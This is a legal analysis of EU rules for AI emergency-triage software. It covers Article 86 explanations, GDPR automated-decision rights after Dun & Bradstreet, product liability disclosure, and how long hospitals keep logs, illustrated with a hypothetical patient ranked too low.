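Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies when the deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it to have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

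The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows that the right to an explanation covers only systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency triage. Most diagnostic AI falls outside Article 86 because it is high-risk under Annex I instead. It is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it.

| System | Route to high-risk status | Right under Article 86? |
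|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks emergency patients | Annex III | Yes |
| Software that classifies emergency calls | Annex III | Yes |
| Software a public authority uses to decide who qualifies for healthcare | Annex III | Yes |
| Software that finds tumours on scans | Medical device law | No |
| The surgical ward's deterioration model | Probably medical device law | Probably not |
| Software that manages medical appointments | Usually none | No |

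The woman could therefore demand an explanation of her place in the queue, but a man whose cancer an AI missed on a scan could not, at least under this article. There is no obvious medical reason to treat them differently.

Osborne Clarke reports that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software that prioritises emergency patients as high-risk, even if it makes no formal clinical assessment, but exclude appointment tools and transcription of emergency calls. Human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification, so software can be high-risk even if a nurse makes the final decision, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

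Triage software can also be a medical device, according to a passage of the draft quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. Article 86 should still apply to such software because it remains on the Annex III list, but a vendor or hospital could dispute this.

A useful answer to the woman might read: "The software placed you eleventh of 14 at 19:42, mainly because we had recorded nausea as your main complaint and your pulse was normal. The nurse saw this order and did not change it." She would learn more from this than from a feature attribution, because it includes what the nurse did. The hospital could write it honestly only if it had kept the rank, the inputs and some record of the nurse's response.

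AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) welcomed the right but questioned its practical impact. Recitals help courts interpret the Act but aren't themselves rules. One describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on an AI's output (DATUREX's *Recital 171*), so a hospital could argue that the ranking was only one of several things the nurse considered.

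### When the duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of these duties in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Already in force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026, with the limits below |
| Product Liability Directive | Products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026 |
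| AI Act, Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26, for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Article 86 was not postponed, but a patient would struggle to use it today because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The Omnibus also exempts systems that are on the market before those rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. One copy on the market by then qualifies the whole model, so a private hospital could buy triage software in 2029 that is exempt from the Act because the vendor sold the same product to another customer in 2027.

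Software that is both a triage system and a medical device has two possible start dates, and the Omnibus doesn't specify which applies. For such software, it establishes only that the vendor must follow the assessment procedure in device law.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The conditions are stricter for health data. Under Article 15, a person subject to such a decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

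The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, assessed her creditworthiness automatically. The contract would have cost €10 a month, and her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

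*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the automated decision. The court held that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

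For the woman in the emergency department, such an explanation might be: "If we had recorded back pain as your main complaint, the software would have ranked you second." She did have back pain, so she would know at once what to challenge. To give this answer reliably, the hospital needs the inputs and software version from that evening.

The judgment may not help her, though, because a nurse accepted the ranking. The decision was not solely automated if the nurse considered her symptoms and agreed with the software, but it arguably was if the nurse pressed "accept" without looking. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court treated a score as an automated decision when another company relied heavily on it. A lawyer could try to extend that reasoning to a nurse who almost never changes the order.

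Article 86 fills much of this gap for triage because it covers decisions in which a person took part. It applies only where no other EU law provides a right to an explanation, so the woman would probably use the GDPR if the software effectively decided and Article 86 if the nurse did. The patient with the missed cancer can rely only on the GDPR, which gives him no right to an explanation if a radiologist really made the diagnosis. He could still ask for a copy of his personal data.

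#### Trade secrets

The Dun & Bradstreet case also concerned trade secrets. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must inform an authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* adds that the organisation must disclose the alleged secret to that authority or court. The ECJ also found an Austrian provision on trade secrets incompatible with EU law, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains.

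A vendor therefore can't withhold a report just by calling it proprietary, as naviHealth allegedly did with nH Predict. But the woman isn't guaranteed to see everything. An authority might decide that she should learn which of her data counted and how her rank would have changed, but not the model's exact weights. That would usually be enough to challenge one decision, though not to test whether the software is biased against women.

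### Evidence in a product liability claim

Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, software is a product, and its manufacturer can be liable for injuries that a defect causes. A hospital that develops triage software for its own use can count as the manufacturer. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers products that were on the market or in service before 9 December 2026.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. Ranking one heart attack patient low probably wouldn't prove a defect, since no triage method catches every heart attack. The release of a better version in 2030 wouldn't prove a defect on its own either.

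The woman would normally have to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She can get help with this in three steps:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her chart, with the times in it, and a cardiologist's report might be sufficient.
2. The court orders the vendor to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as test results for women and any log of her ranking. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the vendor to present the material in a form that is easy to understand.
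3. If the vendor fails to comply, the court presumes that the software was defective. The vendor can try to rebut this.

A court must also presume a defect if the woman shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against this kind of harm. If she still finds it excessively difficult to prove a defect after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, she may need to show only that a defect is likely.

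The fate of the log could make a large difference:

| What happened to the log | Likely effect on the claim against the vendor |
|---|---|
| The vendor has it and refuses to disclose it | The court presumes a defect |
| The vendor deleted it after six months, as the AI Act may allow | Probably no presumption for this reason, because the duty covers only evidence the vendor has |
| The software never logged rankings | The court might presume a defect, if it decides that Article 12 required such a log and exists to prevent this kind of injury |

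The middle row gives vendors a reason to delete logs promptly. But a vendor whose software worked properly would lose its best defence by deleting the log. If the log showed that the nurse had entered the wrong complaint, the vendor could argue that the software ranked the patient sensibly given the information it received. Without the log, the vendor would find it harder to rebut a presumption.

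Whether the nurse acted acceptably is a separate question. Claims against the hospital for poor care depend on national law, and the directive's presumptions don't apply to them. If the court finds that a defect and the nurse's mistake both caused the injury, the mistake doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the woman.

### What each side could obtain

| Who | What they could obtain | When |
|---|---|---|
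| The woman | Notice that the hospital uses AI to rank patients | The AI Act requires the hospital to tell her but gives no exact moment |
| The woman | A copy of her data, including her rank if the hospital kept it | Normally within a month of asking, or three months if the request is complex |
| The woman | An explanation under Article 86 or the GDPR | On request; Article 86 has no deadline, while the GDPR has the same one as for her data |
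| The hospital | The vendor's instructions, with known limits and accuracy | With the software |
| The hospital | Logs under its own control | For at least six months |
| A court | The vendor's logs, test results and design documents | Once she has sued and shown that her claim is plausible |
| A court or data protection authority | Information that the hospital or vendor claims is secret | When either relies on secrecy to refuse an explanation |

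The directive requires disclosure only from the defendant. If the woman sues only the vendor and the hospital has the log, she would have to use national procedures to get the hospital's records. She could also request her own data under the GDPR without suing.

If the same visit took place in December 2026, she could still request her data, and could request an explanation if the software had made the decision alone. But the AI Act wouldn't yet require the hospital to keep a log, and the old product liability rules would still apply to software already in use.

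### Six months of logs and ten years of claims

The Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to sue, starting when she knows, or reasonably should know, about the damage, the defect and who can be held liable. She must also sue within ten years of the day the product went on the market or into service, or within 25 years if the injury takes a long time to appear.

Suppose the woman assumes the emergency department was simply busy. In January 2030 she reads that the software ranked many women with heart attacks too low.

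| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | The hospital buys the software |
| 6 March 2029 | Her visit |
| 6 September 2029 | The six-month minimum for logs ends |
| 10 January 2030 | She learns of the suspected defect |
| 10 January 2033 | Her three years end |
| 1 October 2038 | The ten-year limit ends |

The log could be deleted four months before the patient had any reason to ask for it. If she sued on the last possible day in 2033, it could have been gone for more than three years. A patient who learned of the defect even later could sue until October 2038, nine years after the log's minimum retention period ended.

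The Act requires logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", with a minimum of six months. A regulator could reasonably decide that this means years for emergency triage, where a mistake can cause lifelong injury. Hospitals that want certainty should not wait for such a decision. As with MedLog records, they can keep the rank, the inputs and the software version for as long as they keep the chart. National rules often require hospitals to keep charts for much longer than six months.

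A patient who suspects a problem early can also use the GDPR, which lets people ask an organisation to keep their data, and stop using it for other purposes, when they need it for a legal claim. If the woman had asked the hospital to do this in August 2029, it should have kept the log. But she would have needed to know that the log existed, so the notice about AI should mention the log and how long the hospital keeps it.

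The notice could also count against her, because a vendor might argue that she should have suspected the AI as soon as she knew about it in March 2029, and that her three years began then. That argument is weak if the notice said only that AI was in use, because she could know that without knowing that the AI was defective.

### Are the duties worth their cost?

The best argument for these duties is that patients know so little about the software. Mondaq's *Defective by design* points out that manufacturers typically know far more about their products than the people injured by them, which has long held back claims involving sophisticated technology. The woman can't inspect the ranking software or buy a copy to test.

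The usual objection is cost, and the EU partly accepts it. According to the Omnibus, preparing for the high-risk rules has been a heavier burden than expected, and smaller companies may submit simplified technical documentation. For triage, however, storage is a small part of the cost. An emergency department with 200 patients a day would produce 730,000 rankings in ten years, which would take up less than 4 gigabytes at 5 kilobytes each.

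Finding the right record on request may cost more. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), commissioned by an Austrian ministry, covers how businesses can answer requests under Article 86.

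The privacy objection is more serious because a triage log, like MedLog records, identifies patients and shows how staff respond to the software. The GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, and data protection law takes precedence over the AI Act's retention rule. These rules are a good reason to delete minute-by-minute records of staff clicks, but a much weaker reason to delete a patient's rank and inputs while she can still sue, since the hospital holds similar data in her chart.

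Vendors of medical devices also complain of having to satisfy both the AI Act and medical device law. Speakers at a conference in Barcelona called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. The AI Act already lets vendors combine the paperwork for both laws into a single set of documents.

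The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that vendors can skip the matching duty in the AI Act. These exemptions can cover logging, instructions, human oversight and the vendor's own retention of logs, as long as overall protection doesn't fall. They can't remove the hospital's duty to keep logs or the patient's right to an explanation.

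Removing duplicate safety reports would not harm patients, but changes to the logging rules need more care. Device law could be adequate for finding faults across thousands of patients without requiring a record of an individual patient's place in the queue. If the Commission let vendors drop the AI Act's logging duty because device law seemed adequate, hospitals would still have to keep logs, but the software might not produce useful ones.
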